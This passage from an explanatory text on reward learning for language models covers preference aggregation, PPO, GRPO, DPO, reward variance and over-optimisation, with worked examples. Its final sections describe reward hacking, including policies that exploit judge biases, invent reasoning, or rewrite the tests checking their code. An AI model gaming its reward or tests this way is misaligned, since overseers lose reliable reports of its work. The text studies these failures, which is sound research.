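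This is fairly strong evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but weaker evidence that they judge by regret in particular. Judging by regret requires recognising good decisions, which was easier for the participants because they had learned the exact rewards and could see the whole map. Someone judging one step of a long legal or scientific task may have little idea where it leads.

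### Using an advantage function as a reward

If people do judge by regret, a reward model fitted in the usual way learns the **advantage** of each action, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), rather than its reward. The advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when an agent trains on the advantage as if it were a reward.

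With exact advantages, the mistake does no harm. In Ana's case, checking and handing in the checked report both score 0, and handing in the unchecked report scores −3, so the assistant gets the best possible return, 0, by checking. The advantage is the original reward after shaping, with Φ equal to the value function. This shaping even makes learning easier, because each step's score already reflects what follows, and an agent no longer has to work out that checking leads to a higher return later.

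But small errors can do a lot of harm. Suppose the assistant can also reword the draft, which earns nothing and leaves it with another unchecked draft. Rewording has a *Q* of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so its advantage is −0.8. Now suppose every learned score is 1 too high, which comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal. Checking and then handing in the report earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Rewording earns 0.2 each time, and doing it forever earns 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, so the best policy for these scores is to keep rewording the draft and never hand in the report.

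In experiments on 90 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that such loops explained nearly all the cases in which this misuse of the advantage changed the result. 75 of the 1,080 training runs gave a different result from choosing the action with the highest advantage at each step, and 73 of those differed in the direction expected from the loops. The agent tended to keep going forever if some loop had a positive total, and to finish if all loops had negative totals. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step, reduced the errors but didn't remove them.

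Choosing the highest advantage at each step avoids the problem. In the example, the assistant would check the draft, because 1 is more than 0.2. Knox and colleagues point out that chatbot developers have in effect done this by treating each reply as a separate task, and suggest this may be why a doubtful assumption about human judgement has worked so well.

### Several people behind one score

So far all the judgements have come from Ana, but most reward models learn from many people. Suppose a large group compares three answers, and 51% rank them A, B, C while 49% rank them B, C, A. Everyone judges consistently and without error.

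| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 51% | 33% |
| A with C | 51% | 69% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. B ranks first, even though a majority prefers A to each of the others.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores always rank options by their **Borda count**, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over the other options. Here A's Borda count is 51%, B's is (49% + 100%) / 2 = 74.5%, and C's is 24.5%.

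Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted scores put the options in the same order as their actual average shares. At the best fit, the model's average predicted share for each option must equal the actual average, because otherwise a small change to that option's score would improve the fit. For B, the predictions of 67% against A and 82% against C average 74.5%, which matches the actual average. A higher score always comes with a higher predicted average, and therefore with a higher actual average.

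Pooling isn't always a problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the disagreement is random and affects every option equally, the fitted scores rank options by their average utility. This condition usually holds for ordinary slips, but not for differences between groups of people or other influences on the answers that are hidden from the reward model. If Ana judges reports more harshly on Fridays, a model trained without the day of the week pools her Friday judgements with those from other days by Borda count.

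### Whether putting B first is a fault

A beats every other option head to head. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and many of them think it should always win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose a Condorcet winner among the known defects of Borda count that reward models inherit.

But 49% of people rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. Suppose the majority gives A, B and C utilities of 10, 9 and 0, while the minority gives them 0, 10 and 9. Then A is worth 5.1 on average and B is worth 9.5, so B is much better. Suppose instead that the majority's utilities are 10, 1 and 0, and the minority's are 9.8, 10 and 9.9. Then A is worth 9.9 on average and B only 5.4. Each group gives the same answers in both cases, so no method can tell from these comparisons which option is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove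 that this holds in general, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. If including the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 for the other 20%, average utility rises by 3.2, but a model that learns from comparisons will score an answer with the information below one that leaves it out. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students, but it would also give more influence to anyone with extreme views, which the researchers consider potentially dangerous.

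So choosing B is defensible, but the way it wins is harder to defend, because the result depends on which answers the developer happened to include. Without C, A would win by 51% to 49%. Adding C puts B first, even though nobody ranks C above B. Halpern and colleagues note that this matters especially for language models, which tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. If the sample contained nine versions of C, B's Borda count would rise to about 95% while A's stayed at 51%. One remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone then has to decide what counts as close.

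The method also rewards dishonesty. If the people who prefer A claimed to rank the options A, C, B, the Borda counts would be 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, and A would win.

Developers often replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice before fitting the model, which can also change the winner. The data then has A beating both B and C, and B beating C, so the fitted scores put A first. In this case, the step decides which group gets its way, though the developer may think of it as removing noise.

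### When one score can't fit

Sometimes the majority has no consistent ranking. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, A would have to score ln 2 (about 0.69) more than B, B that much more than C, and C that much more than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair.

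A more capable reward model doesn't solve this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a model that describes answers in more detail loses less information, but also distinguishes more answers and so encounters more of these cycles. On real preference data, the fit was often best at a medium level of detail.

Borda count also describes only an ideal model that can score every answer independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model, which must use the same weights to produce every score, can rank two answers the wrong way round even when everyone prefers the same one. Training chooses the weights that best fit the comparisons overall, so a larger number of other comparisons can override a unanimous judgement if they push the weights the other way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*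 (2026) presents a method of fitting the weights that makes fewer such errors than the usual one, but so far only for models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features.

### Other ways to handle disagreement

A developer can start by finding out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which people had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, without labels showing which standard applied. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted ranges did so only 13% of the time when the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness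 fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement depended on this cautious scoring, because the same model did worse than the ordinary one when they used its average scores. Caution works well when one side of a disagreement is about safety, but in the Pell Grant example it could just as easily suppress the information that a minority needs.

Another approach avoids giving each answer a single score. A **maximal lottery** chooses answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing would win more than half the comparisons against it. It gives each answer a probability of one third in the cycle, and always picks A in the example with 51% and 49%. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards this result by making it compete against versions of itself.

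Maximal lotteries also have a guarantee about average utility. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for people who follow the Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1, where β measures how reliably they choose. When β is large, any method that uses one comparison per person can yield an average utility about β/2 times lower than the best possible. Maximal lotteries do no worse than that, but picking the answer with the highest fitted score can be at least twice as bad. The guarantee weakens as people choose more reliably, because consistent choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

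Collecting more data from each person could supply some of the missing information. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness may prefer the first. If each person makes only one comparison, the result is an even split, just as if everyone were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the kinds of people in the group and how common each is, provided their preferences have a fairly simple structure. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel, although they may take longer just because the answers are long.

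## How the learned reward is used to train language models

However well or badly a reward model represents people's preferences, developers use it to train language models in much the same way.

### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe this as a Markov decision process:

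- The state is the prompt plus the text so far.
- An action is the next token.
- The transitions are certain, because adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text.
- The reward usually comes at the end, when the reward model scores the whole response.

When only the whole response receives a score, developers can set the discount factor to 1, as *ShiQ* (2025) does. Returns stay finite because responses have a maximum length.

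Suppose Ana overspent last month and asks her assistant whether she did. For simplicity, the assistant has only three possible replies, and "Yes", "No" and the figures each count as one token.

| Reply | Probability before training | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 60% | 0 |
| "Yes" | 30% | 1 |
| "Yes", with the figures | 10% | 2 |

A developer can treat the whole reply as a single action. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because the agent acts once and receives its reward. The *Q* of a reply is then its score, and the Bellman equation isn't needed because no further actions follow.

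The assistant writes one token at a time, starting with either "Yes" or "No". After "Yes", it stops 75% of the time and adds the figures 25% of the time, so the value after "Yes" is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. The value before the first token is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5. These calculations use the Bellman equation with an average over the current policy's choices in place of the maximum. They carry the final score back to the first token, where "Yes" is worth 0.75 more than the average start.

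Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually mix these views, fitting the reward model to whole responses and then optimising the policy token by token. This is consistent because the rewards for a response's tokens add up to its score. With the token view, developers can see which part of a response earned that score.

### The objective and its solution

Developers usually maximise the learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref, which is the model before reward training:

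*J*(π) = E *r̂*(*y*) − β KL(π, π_ref)

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(*y*) log [ π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ]

Here *y* is a response to a given prompt, the sum covers all possible responses, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses close to those on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from giving one high-scoring answer every time.

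The best policy for this objective is

π̂(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp( *r̂*(*y*) / β ) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of π_ref(*y*) exp( *r̂*(*y*) / β ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and rearrange:

*r̂*(*y*) = β log [ π̂(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ] + β log *Z*

Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β KL(π, π̂)

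A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So *J* is largest when π is π̂. For Ana's question, the solution gives these probabilities:

| Reply | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 60% | 28% | 0.2% |
| "Yes" | 30% | 38% | 5% |
| "Yes", with the figures | 10% | 34% | 95% |

A response that the reference policy would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Adding the same amount to every response's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies *Z* and every term in it by the same factor. A constant error in the step scores stopped Ana's assistant from checking its reports, but a constant error is harmless here because each response gets one score, regardless of length.

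The formula is easy to use when there are only three possible replies. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can calculate *Z* directly.

### The soft Bellman equation

The same solution has a token-by-token form:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r̂*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s′*)

*V*(*s*) = β log Σ π_ref(*a* | *s*) exp( *Q*(*s*, *a*) / β )

π_ref(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the reference policy writes token *a* next, and the sum covers all tokens. The best policy multiplies that probability by exp( [ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*) ] / β ). These equations work out *Z* by grouping responses that begin in the same way.

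At β = 1, the value after "Yes" is log(0.75 × e¹ + 0.25 × e²), or about 1.36. The value before the first token is β log *Z*, or about 0.77. The best policy starts with "Yes" 72.1% of the time and adds the figures in 47.5% of those cases, so it does both 34% of the time, as in the table.

The equation is called soft because it replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a value that lies between the average and the maximum, as *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. After "Yes", the average score is 1.25 and the maximum is 2. The soft value is 1.26 when β is 10 and 1.86 when β is 0.1.

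### One training step with a value model

Policy-gradient methods approach this solution by trial and error. In **proximal policy optimisation**, or PPO, one training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The algorithm credits the score to the last token and charges every token its share of the KL penalty, β log [ π(*a* | *s*) / π_ref(*a* | *s*) ].
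3. A value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come.
4. The algorithm estimates each token's advantage, *A*, which is how much better things look after the token than the value model predicted before it.
5. The algorithm makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. It also corrects the value model's predictions.

To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, the algorithm maximises the average of

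min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A* )

where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. If ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% brings no further gain. The clip limits movement within one training step, while the KL penalty discourages total movement away from the reference policy.

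Suppose the assistant answers Ana with only "Yes" at the start of training, when the KL penalty is still zero. If the value model is accurate, the simplest estimate of the advantage is 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75 for the word "Yes" and 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 for stopping there. Training therefore encourages "Yes" but discourages leaving out the figures, even though the whole reply scored above average.

### InstructGPT

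OpenAI's InstructGPT combines these parts. The researchers started from GPT-3, a language model trained to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons. The researchers fitted a 6-billion-parameter reward model to these comparisons and ran PPO on another 31,000 prompts, starting the value model as a copy of the reward model.

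PPO made the model worse at some standard language tests. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training greatly reduced this decline.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

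This was strong evidence that the whole procedure worked, but part of the gain came from imitating the contractors' responses. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against a model that had only that first stage of training, which is a better measure of what the later stages added. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. However, the contractors judging the responses were not the customers who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted.

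### Replacing the value model with a group average

PPO's value model is often as large as the policy, which makes training expensive. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) by introducing **group relative policy optimisation**, or GRPO. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the others:

*A*ᵢ = ( *r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores ) / standard deviation of the group's scores

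The rest of the training step is much like PPO. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the group's average score replaces the value model's output as the baseline. DeepSeek later used GRPO beyond mathematics, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training on prompts about coding, writing and role-playing too.

Suppose the assistant answers Ana's question four times, with "No" twice, "Yes" alone once and "Yes" with the figures once. The scores are 0, 0, 1 and 2, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so stopping after "Yes" now gets 0.30, compared with −0.25 with the value model. The larger advantage for adding the figures should correct this over many groups, but that takes more samples. *Reinforcement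 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often use far more responses per prompt with GRPO than with PPO.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make differences that are mostly noise count as much as real ones. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 produce exactly the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 2. If every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

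### Scoring the steps or the final answer

PPO and GRPO differ partly in credit assignment, the problem of working out which choices earned a score. In their survey of reward models, Yu and colleagues call a reward given only at the goal extremely sparse and inefficient to learn from. A developer can supply more information by scoring intermediate steps.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how GRPO works with outcome and process supervision. Under outcome supervision, each response gets one score, and all its tokens share the resulting advantage. Under process supervision, each step gets its own score. GRPO adjusts these scores by comparing them with those of the rest of the group, then gives each token the sum of the adjusted scores from its own step onwards. If the three steps of a maths solution have adjusted scores of 0.8, 0.5 and −1.2, tokens in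 the first step get 0.1 and those in the second get −0.7. Tokens in the third step, where the solution went wrong, get the largest penalty, −1.2.

Scoring each step requires a judge who can tell whether unfinished work is on the right track. The judge may mistake an unusual method for an error, or reward a step that looks good but adds nothing. Scoring only the final answer avoids these problems, but it rewards correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

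Individual steps don't need a separate judge if partial text can be scored in the same way as finished text. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) rewards each token by how much it changes the score of the text so far, measured against a known correct text. These rewards add up to the final score. The paper also shows that the token values satisfy a soft Bellman equation, a connection that became widely useful several years later with the arrival of chatbots.

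### Training without a separate reward model

**Direct preference optimisation** (DPO) avoids reinforcement learning by rearranging the solution above to express the reward in terms of its best policy. Any policy that gives every response some probability is therefore the best policy for an implicit reward, β log [ π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ], plus a constant for each prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues put this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The constant cancels because people compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves

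log-odds of the choice = β log [ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β log [ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ]

The training algorithm adjusts the policy to fit the recorded choices, with the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model. It needs no separate reward model or value model, and the policy doesn't have to generate new responses during training.

Suppose Ana prefers one reply to another 75% of the time, and β is 0.1. The log-odds are ln 3, so the ratio between the two replies' probabilities has to grow by a factor of exp(ln 3 / 0.1) = 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Over a reply of 100 tokens, that is an average change of about 12% per token. The loss depends only on this ratio, so the preferred reply could become less likely as long as the other one falls much further. The lost probability would then go to replies that Ana never compared.

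In 2023 tests with GPT-4 as the judge, summaries from a DPO model beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and it remained unclear how well DPO would handle unfamiliar prompts compared with training with an explicit reward model.

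DPO keeps the assumptions behind a Bradley–Terry reward model. If the data includes many people's choices, the implicit reward pools them in the same questionable way. DPO matches the KL-penalised objective exactly only if there is enough data and the policy is flexible enough to fit it. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so nobody corrects the newly trained policy's mistakes. The developer also can't test a reward model separately before training the policy on it.

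DPO compares whole responses, but the policy it produces also contains a score for each token. In the later paper, Rafailov and colleagues show that at the ideal solution

β log [ π̂(*a* | *s*) / π_ref(*a* | *s*) ] = *r̂*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

This is potential-based shaping, with the soft value function as Φ. In Ana's example at β = 1, "Yes" scores 0.59, adding the figures scores 0.64, and stopping without them scores −0.36. With real data, these token scores are estimates and may be quite uncertain when comparisons are limited.

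### Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

A separate reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training speed also depends on **reward variance**, which measures how much the scores differ among the responses the policy is likely to write. If those responses all get nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

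There is a proven minimum time for the expected reward, learned or true, to rise by a given amount. This minimum scales as the variance of the learned reward to the power −⅓, so reducing the variance a thousandfold makes it ten times longer. Training can be slow even with a highly accurate reward model, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. For example, the model could score the three most common responses 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, in the right order, and give widely different scores only to responses that the policy almost never writes.

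To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a high-quality reward model to stand in for the true reward. One learned reward ranked every pair correctly but left small gaps between scores (variance 0.11). Another ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Training on the less accurate one raised the true reward faster. Across all the rewards they tested, the improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because they included a reward built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with improvement than either did alone, at 0.94.

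For the first few passes, training on some learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. Longer training could reverse this, because the true reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when the policy was trained on a learned reward. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about how fast a policy improves than about where it ends up. Accuracy still matters most when a developer uses a reward model only to pick the best of several finished responses.

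The best reward model also depended on which language model was learning from it, since different models tend to write different responses. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues saw worse training when the reward model and the language model came from different families. GRPO should be less sensitive to small gaps between rewards because it divides by their standard deviation, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions still apply to it in practice.

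### Combining learned scores with programmatic checks

The same training algorithm can use a programmatic check in place of a learned reward. In the GRPO setup that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, a correct answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. If two of eight responses are correct, those two each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58.

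Many tasks are only partly checkable by a program, so researchers now combine program checks with scores from a model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images and choose the scoring method separately for each criterion in a rubric. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time of day, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the right answer, and a program checks it. For other criteria, a language model gives no credit, half credit or full credit. The total reward is the sum of these scores, but a response that fails an essential criterion gets zero, so good presentation can't make up for a wrong answer.

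This method scored a modest 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on checks alone, averaged across 15 benchmarks. The researchers used the same benchmarks to choose which saved version of each model to report, so both methods' scores are probably slightly too high.

Learned judges also add to the computation training requires, because they may have to assess every response on several criteria. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to read judgements from the internal activity of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Using the classifier as the reward for GRPO raised a policy's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge with 8 billion parameters that wrote out its verdicts raised the score only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long. The classifier had learned from GPT-4o's labels,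 so this is good evidence that a small model can imitate a larger judge with little computation, but not that the larger judge was right.

Some of these systems drop the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops it when training a model to use tools for mathematics, where a program checks the answers. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. This seems reasonable when a reliable program scores the responses, but riskier when a learned judge supplies part of the score, as in the image-question system.

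### Agents that act over many steps

When an agent searches the web or places orders, websites and shops supply part of its transcript, so the transitions are no longer deterministic. Treating the whole transcript as a single response can then give the wrong policy.

Suppose the assistant can order from a supermarket, which is worth 2 if the delivery is on time and 0 if it is late, with equal probability. It can also use a corner shop that is always worth 1.2. The reference policy picks each half the time, and β is 1. Applying the earlier solution to whole transcripts gives the supermarket a weight of 0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁰ = 4.19 and the corner shop a weight of e¹·² = 3.32, so the supermarket comes out ahead with 56%. But the formula has also made punctual deliveries more likely, which the assistant can't do. The soft Bellman equation gives the right answer if it averages over what the shop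 might do:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r̂*(*s*, *a*) + E *V*(*s′*)

The supermarket's *Q* is then 1 and its weight is e¹ = 2.72, so the assistant chooses it only 45% of the time. The token-level derivation of DPO also assumes deterministic transitions, so a developer can't apply it without changes to whole transcripts of this kind.

Treating each of the agent's actions as a separate one-step task causes a different problem. If the reward model scores only the immediate result, the assistant gets −1 for checking Ana's report and no credit for the better report that follows. The developer needs either a reward model that scores each action by what it is likely to lead to or a training method that credits earlier actions with later rewards.

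*Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) takes the second approach. It splits each action into tokens and uses a soft Bellman update to pass credit back through them, including credit for rewards from later actions. Plain GRPO with one final score would give every token in a 50-step task the same advantage, even tokens in steps that had to be undone.

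The discount factor γ also matters again in long tasks. With γ = 1 and a score only for the final result, an assistant that takes 50 steps to order Ana's groceries gets the same reward as one that takes five, apart from any KL penalty. If Ana cares about the delay, the developer has to penalize it in the reward or choose a lower γ.

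## Why optimising a learned reward can lower the true one

Training on a learned reward usually improves a language model at first, because the reward model scores most of its responses accurately. If training continues long enough, the scores can keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this **over-optimisation**. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

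### A rare mistake that takes over

Gans gives an example small enough to work out by hand, in which a language model has three possible responses to a prompt. Each response's true quality is the probability that it is acceptable.

| Response | Probability before training | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

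The learned reward weights true quality at 60% and an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, at 40%. Response C has so much of this feature that it scores highest, despite being the worst.

This reward model would do well in ordinary tests. On responses the language model writes before training, the reward model's scores correlate at 0.88 with true quality. Given random pairs of different responses from this set, it would pick the better one 92% of the time, because C rarely appears.

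The KL-penalised solution multiplies each response's probability by exp( *r̂* / β ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A lower β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation:

| β | Probability of C | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
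| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, which improves true quality. Once B is almost gone, training can raise the learned reward further only by replacing A with C. Each of these replacements increases the learned reward by 0.02 and lowers true quality by 0.5. True quality peaks when β is about 0.035 and falls below its starting value when β is below about 0.008. A developer who watched only the learned reward would see a small, steady improvement throughout.

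Not every imperfect reward model produces this pattern. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding a constant to every score changes nothing. He also cites work finding that when the highest-scoring of several responses is picked, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model overrates the responses that training makes more common.

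### What the reward leaves out

A reward can also fail because it omits something the principal cares about. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions to what economists call incomplete contracts. Contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee every situation, and because some terms would be too expensive to write or impossible for a court to verify. If Ana hires a caterer, the contract may say nothing about using her neighbour's garden as a kitchen. The caterer still knows not to use it, because law and custom supply the missing terms. An agent trained on a reward function lacks those terms unless someone finds a way to teach them.

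Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove how bad the result can be. In their model, the principal's utility depends on several attributes of the world, but the agent's reward depends on only some of them. Suppose Ana spends £100 a week on food, part of it on taste and the rest on health. Her utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, while the agent's reward counts only the money spent on taste:

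| Spent on taste | Spent on health | Ana's utility |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | £80 | 7.38 |
| £50 | £50 | 7.82 |
| £90 | £10 | 6.80 |
| £99 | £1 | 4.60 |
| £99.99 | £0.01 | 0.00 |

Moving money from health to taste helps until the split is even, and then harms her without limit. Under the theorem's conditions, the agent ends up pushing every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level:

- The principal always prefers more of each attribute.
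- The attributes compete for a limited resource, so the agent can always gain something by cutting an omitted one.
- The agent continues until no further gain is possible.

Utility falls without limit only if the harm from the omitted attributes also outgrows any gain from the others. It does here because a logarithm has no lower limit. If Ana's utility were instead the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, it would fall only from 14.1 at the even split to 10 with everything allocated to taste.

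These conditions are strict. A reward model fitted to Ana's overall judgements will reflect health to some extent if she thinks about it when judging. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a milder case, where the agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what the principal wants. They build on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones.

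Suppose Ana cares equally about the accuracy and the presentation of her spending reports, but the evaluation covers only presentation. The assistant has 10 units of effort, and each kind of quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation determines 80% of the assistant's priorities and Ana's own preferences determine the other 20%, presentation has a weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and accuracy a weight of only 0.2. The assistant then spends 9.6 units on presentation and 0.4 on accuracy. The total quality is 3.72, compared with 4.47 for an even split.

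Wang and Huang prove that an agent never puts more effort into an omitted quality than is ideal, and usually puts in less, which is why they call reward hacking inevitable. But they compare the agent with the best possible allocation of effort, not with its behaviour before training, so an assistant that used to do everything badly could still improve a great deal.

They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools needs one check, 10 tools need 55 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. A developer who can make five checks per tool covers 91% of the checks for 10 tools, but only 10% for 100 tools. This argument seems too pessimistic for many tasks, because one judgement can cover many interactions. For example, Ana can tell whether the right dinner arrived without inspecting every pair of tools the assistant used.

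### Why almost any learned reward can be hacked

In 2022 Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues formally defined reward hacking. A **proxy**, a reward that stands in for the true one, is hackable if switching from some policy to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias note in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) that very few proxies are unhackable. An unhackable proxy has to rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, except in trivial cases where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

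This is surprising, because some proxies look harmless. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish decent grocery orders from excellent ones:

| Policy | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 5 | 5 |
| Excellent | 10 | 5 |

Switching from one of these three policies to another never raises the learned return while lowering the true one, but switching from a mixture of them can. Suppose an assistant is excellent 90% of the time and careless 10% of the time, so its true return is 9 and its learned return is 4.5. If training makes it decent all the time, its learned return rises to 5 and its true return falls to 5.

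The theorem assumes that the agent can mix policies in this way, or at least vary its behaviour continuously. When an agent has only a fixed list of policies, a proxy can be both useful and unhackable, as it is for the three policies in the table. The theorem also covers only whether a harmful switch exists, and training may never make that switch. Nearly every useful reward model is hackable in this sense, so the definition doesn't help a developer choose between them.

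Outside this theory, researchers use "reward hacking" more loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the cases by what the policy exploits. The policy may exploit surface features, such as length or an agreeable tone. It may also make up reasoning for a guessed answer, exploit a judge's biases, or rewrite the tests meant to check its code.

### Where the turning point comes from

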